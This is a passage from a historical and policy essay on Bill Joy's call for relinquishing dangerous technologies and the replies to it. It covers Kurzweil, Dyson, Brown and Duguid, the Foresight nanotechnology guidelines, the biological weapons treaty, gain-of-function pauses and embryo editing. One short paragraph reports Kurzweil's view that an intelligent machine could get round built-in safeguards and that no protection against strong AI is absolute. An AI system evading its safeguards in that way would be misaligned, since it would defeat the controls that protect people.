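In his reply of 23 October 2000, Kurzweil conceded much more. He shared Joy's concerns, had helped to cause them, and often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics. He thought most forecasters were too cautious because they assumed that progress would continue at its present rate. He estimated that the rate was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. (Ten decades, each with twice the progress of the one before, give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.) If he was right, both the dangers Joy feared and the benefits that a halt would postpone were close.

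Kurzweil objected to Joy's remedy. He wrote that the question was how broadly to relinquish technology. Kaczynski would have given up all of it. Giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, was slightly less sweeping, but Kurzweil thought that untenable too. He favoured giving up particular dangerous designs, and said that he and Joy differed only on the "granularity" of relinquishment. Joy's essay partly supports this, since it left room for acceptable work in genetics and electronics.

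Kurzweil argued against giving up whole fields, partly because of the harm it would do. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technique. He also thought that in a competitive economy, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. His other objections were about feasibility.

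Kurzweil argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are entangled. He quoted an unnamed observer, who wrote that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. He then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, as he had done in the book that startled Joy. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts are entangled but disagreed with him about whether technology does more good than harm.

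This is a problem for Kurzweil's own proposal. If nobody can separate the good parts from the bad, then fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only the bad parts, is impossible. He could reply that the benefits and dangers are entangled in the underlying science but can be separated in finished designs. An engineer can keep all of the chemistry and still refuse to build a self-copying machine that can live outdoors. Joy, however, feared the knowledge itself. If the science that everybody needs for medicine is enough for a hostile person to work out the dangerous design, then a promise by engineers not to build it gives little protection.

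Kurzweil's other argument is that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller things. In his 2003 testimony he said that electronic and mechanical parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 by volume, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He said hundreds of separate efforts were driving the trend. Stopping nanotechnology would therefore mean stopping nearly all technology, which he thought only a totalitarian government like that of *Brave New World* could do.

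The argument depends on using "nanotechnology" in two senses. Ordinary computer chips already met the definition Kurzweil gave the committee, because their features were smaller than 100 nanometres, and banning them would be hopeless. But Joy feared the replicating assembler, and shrinking chips does not automatically lead to one. The physicist Freeman Dyson made this distinction in a review in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, noting that chips were nanotechnology's most useful products so far and could not replicate themselves or anything else. Kurzweil must have seen the difference too, because his clearest example of something to relinquish was a machine that replicates in nature.

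### The Foresight guidelines

That example came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. A workshop in Monterey, California, drew up the first version of its guidelines on 19–21 February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Drexler and Merkle both took part. Version 3.7 followed in June 2000. According to the background notes in the *Foresight Guidelines*, the organisers invited Joy to discuss the previous draft in May 2000, the month More accused him of ignoring such work. Joy suggested that developers should have to carry insurance, an idea he was still promoting in 2004.

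The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The other rules support it. Some, such as the artificial "vitamin", repeat Drexler's safeguards of 1986, and others are new. Under the rules, devices should have termination dates, replicating systems should leave an audit trail, and builders should divide a device's control signals so that no part can work by itself.

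The cleverest rule is that a device carrying its own blueprint should store it encrypted, so that any copying error scrambles it. In living things, many copying errors produce an organism that still works but is slightly different, and natural selection acts on the difference. If every error ruins the blueprint, the faulty copy does nothing and the machines cannot evolve.

The guidelines also say that anyone should be able to buy what the machines produce unless it threatens global security, but that only developers who accept the rules should get the manufacturing technology. Enforcement would begin with professional pressure and lower insurance premiums for those who complied. Later versions might add laboratory certificates, unannounced inspections and legal penalties. The model was the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed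 voluntarily.

Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed theirs. The nanotechnology company Zyvex, where Merkle worked, endorsed them in June 2000. They came closest to legal force in 2003, when the House of Representatives used them in drafting a nanotechnology bill. The bill called for a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, for their release and for encryption. The final law required a study only of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible, as Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, still called the text a draft seven years after the workshop.

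In nanotechnology, fine-grained relinquishment meant a voluntary promise not to build a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, so the promise was easy to make and to keep. Its value would depend on whether engineers still kept it once breaking it became profitable.

### Merkle's broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's other example would make the promise part of the machine. Earlier designs for self-copying machines, like living organisms, carry a complete set of their own plans. By the end of 1992 Merkle had arrived at a design that takes the plans out. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contains a description of it, and it works roughly as follows:

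1. A large, conventional computer holds the plans and does all the calculation once.
2. The computer turns the plans into very simple instructions, such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.
3. It sends these to a great many constructors at the same time, for instance as pressure waves through the liquid around them. A constructor is a molecular machine that can do little more than receive an instruction and move its arm.
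4. Each constructor carries out the instruction as it arrives and does not keep a copy of the plans.
5. The operator can broadcast instructions for building more constructors and, when there are enough, switch to instructions for a product.

The constructors stop working when the broadcast stops. One that escapes into the soil has no plans to follow and no fuel, which came from the liquid it left behind. Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders". They are also smaller and simpler than a machine that has to carry a computer, so an engineer has a practical reason to choose the safe design. This is an advantage over the other rules, most of which add a burden.

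Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, which would make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in this respect. Freitas and Merkle disagree in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, since the DNA in a cell's nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins as instructed. The disagreement is mostly about words, and Kurzweil's practical point holds, because a cell carries its own broadcasting station, which nobody outside can switch off. For the same reason, the safeguard was of no use in genetics, where the danger was nearest. Kurzweil hoped that engineers would eventually replace DNA with codes supplied by nanotechnology.

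The design prevents accidents. It does nothing about a person who wants a free-living replicator, because that person will build something else.

### The version of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil discussed totalitarian relinquishment separately from broad and fine-grained relinquishment. He still held that broad relinquishment would prolong human suffering and make the dangers worse. But he now allowed that well-defined temporary moratoriums, like the one biologists had observed in the 1970s, might occasionally be necessary, though probably not for nanotechnology.

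He was also franker about the limits of the safeguards. In his version of the broadcast architecture, a device has to get its replication codes from outside each time. Somebody could redesign it to keep the codes and pass them to its copies. Encryption might help for a while, but he pointed out how easily people had defeated the protections on music files. He concluded that every safeguard works only against opponents up to a certain level of skill, so society must keep its defences at least a step ahead, or no more than a short step behind. His most urgent recommendation in 2005 was to spend much more on defence, starting with antiviral medicine.

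Kurzweil had much less to offer on intelligent machines. The broadcast architecture relies on devices being too simple to get round it, and an intelligent machine is by definition clever enough to do so. He wrote that there could be no absolute protection against strong AI, by which he meant machines of human intelligence and above. He proposed strengthening liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, and letting an open market develop AI in small steps that customers could accept or reject, so that the machines would absorb those values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added. Fine-grained relinquishment was a proposal about biology and nanotechnology, and his plan for AI did not name any work that people should give up.

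### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil's best evidence that defences can keep up was the history of computer viruses, which copy themselves and had not existed a few decades earlier. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded with countermeasures, and in 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. In 2003 he added that the software industry had achieved this without regulation or licences for its practitioners.

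He anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, and thought this strengthened his case. Because viruses are mostly harmless, he argued, more people are willing to write them and everyone else is relaxed about stopping them. A lethal replicator would have fewer authors and face a far more determined response.

He is probably right about both effects, but the comparison fails in other ways. Joy was worried about the worst case, and a small average loss doesn't rule out one outbreak that kills everybody. Computer users can also restore a damaged machine from a copy or, as *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) noted, disconnect it from the network, but nobody can do either with a human body. Kurzweil himself told the House committee that biology lacks the feature he praised in software, since scientists who develop vaccines have to follow slow regulations,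 while a terrorist does not need approval for his "innovations".

The main difference is how the software defences came about. In 2005 Kurzweil described them as the result of incremental responses to each new challenge, and expected a defence against hostile nanomachines to develop in a similar way. This method requires survivors who can learn from each attack. Yet in the same chapter he described a two-stage attack in which replicators first spread thinly around the world, at about one part in a thousand trillion of living matter, and only then multiply. From that density, about 50 doublings would consume all of it. In his scenario this takes about ninety minutes, or less than two minutes per doubling. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could start building a defence at that point, and wanted one in place beforehand.

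In the imaginary dialogue that follows, Charles Darwin asks whether a hacker might alter the defending machines so that they copy themselves endlessly. Kurzweil's character answers that "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" The answer is honest, but Kurzweil had a better reply to Joy's worry about autoimmunity, that an immune system is worth its risks.

### Brown and Duguid: the brakes outside the laboratory

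Brown and Duguid, who had already objected that Joy skipped the large steps between a first result and a catastrophe, also questioned an assumption he shared with his transhumanist critics. Joy saw nothing to slow the new technologies, and More and Kurzweil thought nothing could, or nothing short of tyranny. Brown and Duguid argued in April 2000 that such predictions come from tunnel vision, because forecasters look at a technology by itself and leave out the governments, courts, protest movements, markets and professional networks that shape what happens to it.

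Their main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home. Their longer reply of 2001 added that as late as 1974 experts still forecast some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100, because environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and accidents had limited construction. In their view, the same thing was happening to genetically engineered food. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable, but soon Europe had put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. The licence for StarLink, an engineered maize, earned Aventis less than $1 million, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

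These cases weaken More's argument that relinquishment needs the agreement of six billion people. Humanity never reached an agreement about nuclear power or engineered maize, yet opponents slowed both considerably. But they did it by putting pressure on large companies that needed permits, investors and customers, none of which someone making a plague in secret needs. Opponents also slowed the technologies people objected to, which were not necessarily the dangerous ones. They stopped thousands of power stations while the stocks of nuclear warheads grew for decades.

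Brown and Duguid also argued that self-replication is never autonomous, since anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. Their example was Thomas Malthus's worry about human self-replication. Malthus assumed that population would double every generation while food supplies grew by a fixed amount, which implied 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. In fact the population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace. The argument is a good one for nanotechnology, because the first artificial replicators would be fragile and would depend on a carefully prepared environment that their makers could control.

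The argument is less convincing for disease. Brown and Duguid wrote that a virus must not be too efficient, or it will kill its host and destroy its own means of reproduction. That explains why viruses that kill too efficiently tend not to last. It does not protect the hosts who catch one before it dies out, and a person who designs a virus as a weapon may not care whether it lasts.

Brown and Duguid saw some use in Joy's warning, because such prophecies can lead people to act and so prevent what they predict. They hoped that Joy would turn out to be wrong for that reason. But they considered his appeal to the consciences of individual scientists weak compared with the danger. They wanted new institutions, like the associations and antitrust laws that Americans created in response to industrialisation around 1900, or the agencies that followed the atomic bomb. They also warned that exaggerating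 a threat is itself harmful. Malthus's calculations had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and too much fear of new technologies could make civil liberties seem dispensable.

### Dyson's defence of free inquiry

Dyson's review was about Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller in which swarms of tiny robots escape from a company's laboratory. He showed that the swarms were physically impossible. The top speed of a small flyer is roughly proportional to its length, so a robot the size of a blood cell could fly at most a tenth of an inch a second, far too slow to chase a person. But he accepted what he took to be the book's message, that biological knowledge would be as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology had been in the twentieth.

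Dyson then recounted a debate with Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. The organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position and expected Joy to take an extreme precautionary one, so that the debate would be interesting. But The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) presents the review simply as a libertarian response to Joy. In Dyson's account, the precautionary view forbids any action that carries some risk of a major disaster, whatever the benefits, while the libertarian view weighs risks against benefits and counts lost freedom among the harms. Joy's essay is less strict than the precautionary view as Dyson defined it, since Joy approved of golden rice.

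Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but complained that Joy had overlooked how well biologists had handled the dangers of their own work. They had paused gene splicing in the 1970s and then kept to their own rules for twenty-five years without a serious health hazard. Dyson also explained why the United States gave up biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson happened to be a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger and persuaded him that the weapons endangered Americans more than any enemy. Kissinger then persuaded President Nixon.

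Dyson opposed control over inquiry itself. Joy had by then published a list of first steps in the *Washington Post*, which included international control of dangerous knowledge and giving up the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds. Dyson called this censorship and answered it with John Milton's *Areopagitica* of 1644, a plea to the English Parliament against the licensing of books. Milton admitted that books could be as dangerous as dragon's teeth, which in myth spring up as armed men, but he wanted the authorities to watch them and punish them "thereafter", once they had done harm, and never suppress them in advance. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". He thought the parallel was close because Parliament, in a time of religious wars, had good reason to fear that books would cause deaths, which nobody could undo.

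This is an objection to Joy's goal, and it would remain even if a ban on dangerous knowledge worked perfectly. Its weakness is the word "thereafter", which assumes that people will survive to judge the books and punish their authors. The wars of the seventeenth century left such people, but the events Joy was talking about might not. Dyson also contradicted the principle when he praised biologists for forbidding the most dangerous experiments before any harm had happened. His real disagreement with Joy seems to be about who should decide, since he trusted scientists to restrain themselves but did not trust governments to restrain them. Joy later moved a good way towards Dyson's position by proposing guilds of scientists.

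### Whether bans fail or only leak

Kurzweil had argued that giving up a whole field would only push it underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The participants in the Foresight workshop made a similar argument. They wrote that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory remove the risk, but that under a 99.99 percent effective ban, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop the technology anyway. Partly for this reason, they did not endorse any treaty.

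Some people would almost certainly evade a ban, but it is less clear that they would get far. Kurzweil described nanotechnology as the product of hundreds of open projects that build on one another. A secret group could not publish, recruit freely or draw on new results from a field that had closed down. Joy's lone attacker would face the same limits and have less published work to copy. So underground work should be slower than open work, perhaps much slower. Kurzweil called it "unimpeded", but that is true only in the sense that ethics and regulation would not restrain it.

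The Foresight figure compares a leaky ban with perfect safety, but the proper comparison is with no ban. Suppose, for illustration, that open development carried a 2 percent chance each year that someone would release a catastrophic replicator, and that a leaky ban reduced this to 0.2 percent. Over 50 years, the ban would cut the risk of a release from about 64 percent to about 10 percent.

However, open development might also produce a defence that stops nine releases in ten. The risk would then be the same with or without a ban, and the ban would only have deprived people of the benefits. This is the strongest form of Kurzweil's argument, but it works only against a ban on a whole field, which would stop work on defences too. A ban on specific weapons leaves defenders free to continue. More was right that reckless developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment, but that is no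 reason for others to refuse it too.

Dyson drew some evidence from the treaty against biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks after 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then broke it on a vast scale until 1991. This is almost exactly what More predicted, with the responsible disarmed and a hostile government armed. Dyson accepted that nobody could verify compliance, but he still thought the world far better off with the convention, because without it no country would have legal grounds to complain or act when it discovered a weapons programme.

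The Soviet case also shows that a government, with its own laboratories and budget, can do much more in secret under a ban than the terrorists Kurzweil had in mind. No catastrophe followed from the one-sided disarmament, but Nixon could accept it because Americans could hardly imagine wanting to use the weapons. The case is therefore a poor guide to a technology that would give its owner a decisive advantage, as Drexler expected both replicators and AI to do.

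## What was given up in biology and nanotechnology, 2000 to 2026

More and Kurzweil had argued that nobody could make the world give up a useful but dangerous technology, because somebody would carry on in secret. By 2026 people had given up, or asked others to give up, at least eight things in biology and nanotechnology. The results are mixed, and in some of the best-known cases nothing was given up.

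### Biological weapons

Joy's model for relinquishment was the US renunciation of biological weapons, which President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969. Nixon added toxins the following February, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The weapons programme had only just succeeded, after 25 years of work. The United States therefore gave up weapons it already had, which is more than Joy was asking for in nanotechnology or robotics.

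Joy attributed Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons to the fear that others would copy them. That was part of the reason, but a six-month review by the National Security Council had also concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. They were unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving them up. The decision allowed defensive research to continue. Nixon told the public that this research might lead to better immunisation against any disease, which was a real benefit. But the research also meant that foreign governments could not easily tell whether the Americans had stopped work on weapons.

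The Soviet government apparently thought that the American biological weapons programme had never ended. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened the existing Soviet belief. The Federation of American Scientists summarises their book in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

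The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 while expanding its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes this expansion as essentially the opposite of Nixon's decision and attributes it to new techniques for altering genes. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the programme became the largest and most sophisticated that any country has had, and it breached the treaty for more than fifteen years.

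The convention had no inspectors, so outsiders had to rely on intelligence, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call meagre and often of dubious value for the 1970s. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory and a breach of the convention, but could not prove it. Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin admitted the army's responsibility in 1992, thirteen years after the accident, and scientists led by Matthew Meselson, who had helped to persuade Nixon in 1969, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

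The Soviet programme also partly supports Joy's idea that research in one country arms another. In the 1970s the American government declassified many documents from its old programme, and Soviet engineers seem to have used them, since one of their small bombs closely resembled an American design. The government moved to reclassify many of the documents in 2001, but by then the reports had circulated for more than 35 years, so their release could not be reversed, unlike the decision to give up the weapons.

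In his essay, Joy went straight from the American decision to the treaty, as if the treaty had simply secured the decision. The decision has lasted for more than half a century, as far as anyone knows, which is evidence against the claim that relinquishment is impossible. But the treaty failed to bind the country it most needed to bind, which fits More's prediction that hostile governments would ignore a ban.

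However, other countries did not resume open programmes in response to the Soviet breach, perhaps because the Soviet Union had to hide its work and so could not use the weapons to threaten anybody.

### The treaty since 2000

By 2001, governments had drafted a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said that inspections would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk and would not catch cheats. Joy had foreseen the conflict over trade secrets, but the negotiators found no way to protect them that satisfied the United States.

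The talks then stalled for 21 years, until a conference in 2022 put verification back on the agenda and created a working group. The group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026. The observer Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 percent of the text. Only five working days remained, scheduled for 7–11 December (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

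Agreement in December would not bring inspections. In August, 54 years after the signing, delegates were still negotiating paragraphs on verification that only set out which topics later discussions might cover. Guthrie also heard some delegates wonder whether to move the effort to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

The US State Department's 2025 compliance report said that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme and has had the capability since at least the 1960s, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department also said that nobody had verified the dismantling of a Chinese programme that lasted until at least the late 1980s, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Russia officially denies that the Soviet programme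 ever existed. The American assessments could be wrong, as the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons was in 2003, and without inspections there is no neutral way to check them. The convention lets countries complain to the UN Security Council, but only Russia has done so, in 2022, over a debunked story about weapons in Ukraine, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

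Even so, no government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons, whereas several parade their nuclear weapons. This is an achievement, and it supports Dyson's view that the treaty is worth having. But it is much less than Joy wanted, because he feared people who do not care what governments can decently admit to.

### A moratorium on nanomaterials

The ETC Group, a small organisation that had campaigned against genetically engineered crops under its old name, RAFI, made the first organised attempt to stop nanotechnology. In July 2002 it called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002). The group cited a speaker's claim at a US Environmental Protection Agency meeting that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals.

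On 28 January 2003, ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) announced an 80-page report that made the longer case. Pat Mooney, the group's director, said the technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". The group gave two reasons. Nanotechnology was useful in nearly every industry, so no agency took the lead. Many of the products were very small versions of familiar compounds, so regulators assumed they had already dealt with them, although materials at that scale can behave in new ways.

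The report made two demands, which people often confused. One was a moratorium on commercial nanomaterials, which were already on sale. The other was a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had described (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). According to Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, the group wrote that such work "must not proceed—even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. This second demand was for broad relinquishment of one field, but its condition concerned public consent as much as danger, unlike most of what Joy wrote.

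Critics mostly answered the second demand. *Reason* pointed out that Mooney himself thought the technology might end hunger and disease, and accused him of wanting to delay this. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) opposed a halt to all research, though it quoted only ETC's call for a commercial moratorium. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) returned to the more modest demand, complaining that there seemed to be no rules in Europe or North America to protect workers and consumers from nanoparticles.

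No government adopted either moratorium. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no case for a halt, but they recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals and avoiding their release as far as possible until more was known. Regulation came slowly, product by product. The European Union has required labels on nanomaterials in cosmetics since 2013, and in 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring, partly because its safety agency could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. ETC was therefore right that rules were missing, but its remedy failed. Many companies in many countries already made these materials, customers wanted them, and the disputed harm was to health, not to the survival of the species.

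### What became of assemblers

Molecular manufacturing did not go ahead either. What mattered was the argument over whether an assembler could work at all, and the call for a moratorium played no part.

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He first explained why assemblers would have to copy themselves. One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make a mole of material, or 12 grams in the case of carbon. After 50 doublings, about a thousand trillion assemblers could do the same work in half a second.

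Smalley then gave two reasons why it could not be built. He argued that a machine has to control all the atoms around the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for that many manipulating arms because the arms are themselves made of atoms. He called this the problem of fat fingers. His second objection, the problem of sticky fingers, was that an arm that picks up an atom will often be unable to let go of it.

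Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and press them together, so that they reacted only there. He argued that a cell's ribosomes show that molecular machines can build to a plan. In their exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead. He also accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

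Neither man won the debate outright. Smalley's argument about fingers misdescribed Drexler's design, but his question about the chemistry was a good one. Drexler answered it with principles and calculations but no working device. A committee of the US National Research Council carried out the study that Congress had ordered in the 2003 law. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate machines like Drexler's might become, and it called for experiments.

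By then Drexler had withdrawn part of his warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. In their design, small machines fixed inside a factory make tiny parts, and larger machines join the parts into a product, which can be another factory. Output can therefore still grow exponentially, but no single machine copies itself, and none can move about or feed on natural materials. They thought that building a dangerous replicator with advanced nanotechnology would be very difficult, that there would be little reason to do it, and that such machines "can and should be prohibited". They expected ordinary weapons made in these factories to be the bigger problem.

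This is the best argument for fine-grained relinquishment, because it is specific about what to give up and shows that industry would lose nothing by giving it up. It also weakens Joy's case about accidents, which rested on the assumption that useful nanotechnology must replicate itself in the open. It does little to address deliberate attacks, as the two men more or less admitted.

The promise had not been tested by 2026, because no one had announced an assembler. Chemists had made molecular motors and even a molecule that strings a few amino acids together in order. Governments had spent billions on nanotechnology, but nearly all of it went to materials, electronics and medicine. This should not be counted as restraint, but it bears on whether a technology is inevitable, since a field can have the hundreds of separate projects that Kurzweil counted and still not develop as predicted.

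### Joy and Kurzweil on the 1918 flu

In October 2005 American government and university scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. The Department of Health and Human Services put the full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days Kurzweil called for its removal, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), and he then wrote an article with Joy for the *New York Times*.

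In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome "extremely foolish". They described the genome as "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" and thought publishing it was worse than publishing plans for an atomic bomb, for two reasons. Making a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while making a virus requires no rare materials. A bomb in a modern city might also kill a million people, while a contagious virus might kill tens or hundreds of millions. The first reason is almost the same as the core argument of Joy's 2000 essay.

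Joy and Kurzweil proposed something narrower. Scientists could publish particular findings, such as which mutation might explain the virus's severity, without the whole sequence, and could share the rest with researchers who gave security assurances. The two men also wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally to limit such publications, and they called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Each had moved towards the other's position. Joy had written in 2000 that shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat, but he now supported a large defensive programme. Kurzweil now supported limits on what scientists may publish, after years of warning about driving knowledge underground.

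Kurzweil and Joy did not get the genome withdrawn, and the sequence is still public. They admitted that un-publishing it was like trying to get the horses back into the barn. *Science* had required the authors to deposit the genome before it would print the paper, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research and supported publication.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the sequence. Experiments on mice in 2010 suggested that vaccination against the 2009 swine flu, a relative of the 1918 strain, also protects against the older virus, so the danger is probably smaller than the article implied. Publication also let other laboratories study what made the virus so deadly. But twenty-one years without an attack is weak evidence that publication was safe. If the chance of misuse were 1 percent a year, there would be about an 81 percent chance of no misuse in that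 time. The risk also continues, and the skill and equipment needed to use the sequence have become cheaper since publication.

### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

The same dispute returned in 2011, when two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. Such work is called gain-of-function research, though the term is loose, because many harmless experiments also give an organism a new function.

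The federal biosecurity board asked the journals to withhold the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of both papers, and the journals published them in full. As at Asilomar, a small profession stopped its work and then resumed under more rules.

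After several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House in October 2014 stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, which examined only a handful of projects over the next several years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and a suspension in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

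A government can check a funding pause fairly easily, since it knows what it pays for, but it cannot use one to control work that a company or another government finances. The pause also depended on the definition of gain-of-function research. Scientists and politicians still argue over whether some American-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause met that definition. They mostly agree on what the laboratory did in the disputed experiments but disagree about what the term covers. Drexler had predicted in 1986 that bans would fail because of disputes over definitions, although he was thinking of nanotechnology and AI.

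Most of the affected researchers stopped work twice, but both pauses were temporary. The flu researchers ended the first themselves and the government ended the second, while scientists still disagreed about the risks. By Kurzweil's argument, the funding pause should have driven the work underground, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Cloning people and editing embryos

The announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997 led almost at once to calls for a ban on cloning people. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks. The Council of Europe opened a protocol against it for signature in 1998, and dozens of countries have passed laws against it. A worldwide treaty failed because some governments wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, including for medical research, and others did not. In 2005 the United Nations instead adopted a nonbinding declaration by 84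 votes to 34. The United States has never had a federal law against cloning people.

No one is known to have cloned a person. In December 2002 a company connected with a religious sect, the Raëlians, claimed a birth but never let independent scientists test the child. Technical difficulty explains much of the early restraint. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists did not clone monkeys by the same basic method until 2018, when 79 embryos produced two surviving infants. Similar success rates in humans would mean miscarriages and dying infants on a scale that no doctor could defend. Restraint is now partly a choice, because laboratories can make cloned human embryos and cloned primates have been born.

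Human reproductive cloning is easy to give up because hardly anybody wants a clone. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, cloning gives a country no military or economic advantage, and anyone who cloned a child would face prison in many places. A ban of this sort can succeed even if it has gaps, as one would expect from Brown and Duguid's argument about social pressure.

Editing the genes of embryos attracts more interest because it might spare children from inherited disease, and in this case restraint failed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and he had used a forged ethics approval. The experiment became public when journalists found his trial registration and he released videos. Joy had hoped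 that researchers would report one another, but several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans beforehand and none raised a public alarm.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in 2021. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries had called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Under their proposal, each country would then decide for itself after public notice and discussion. No international body imposed the moratorium, but an international summit in London in 2023 judged the practice unacceptable for the time being.

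Nobody has announced another birth from an edited embryo since, but the restraint is under more strain than it was. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, promising not to go ahead unless it proved safe. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since the end of 2015 from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos, but the ban is a clause in the annual budget and would lapse if it were not renewed.

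### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case, mirror bacteria, comes closest to what Joy asked for. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms for both. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins for years, and some are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Several groups hoped to build a whole mirror cell one day.

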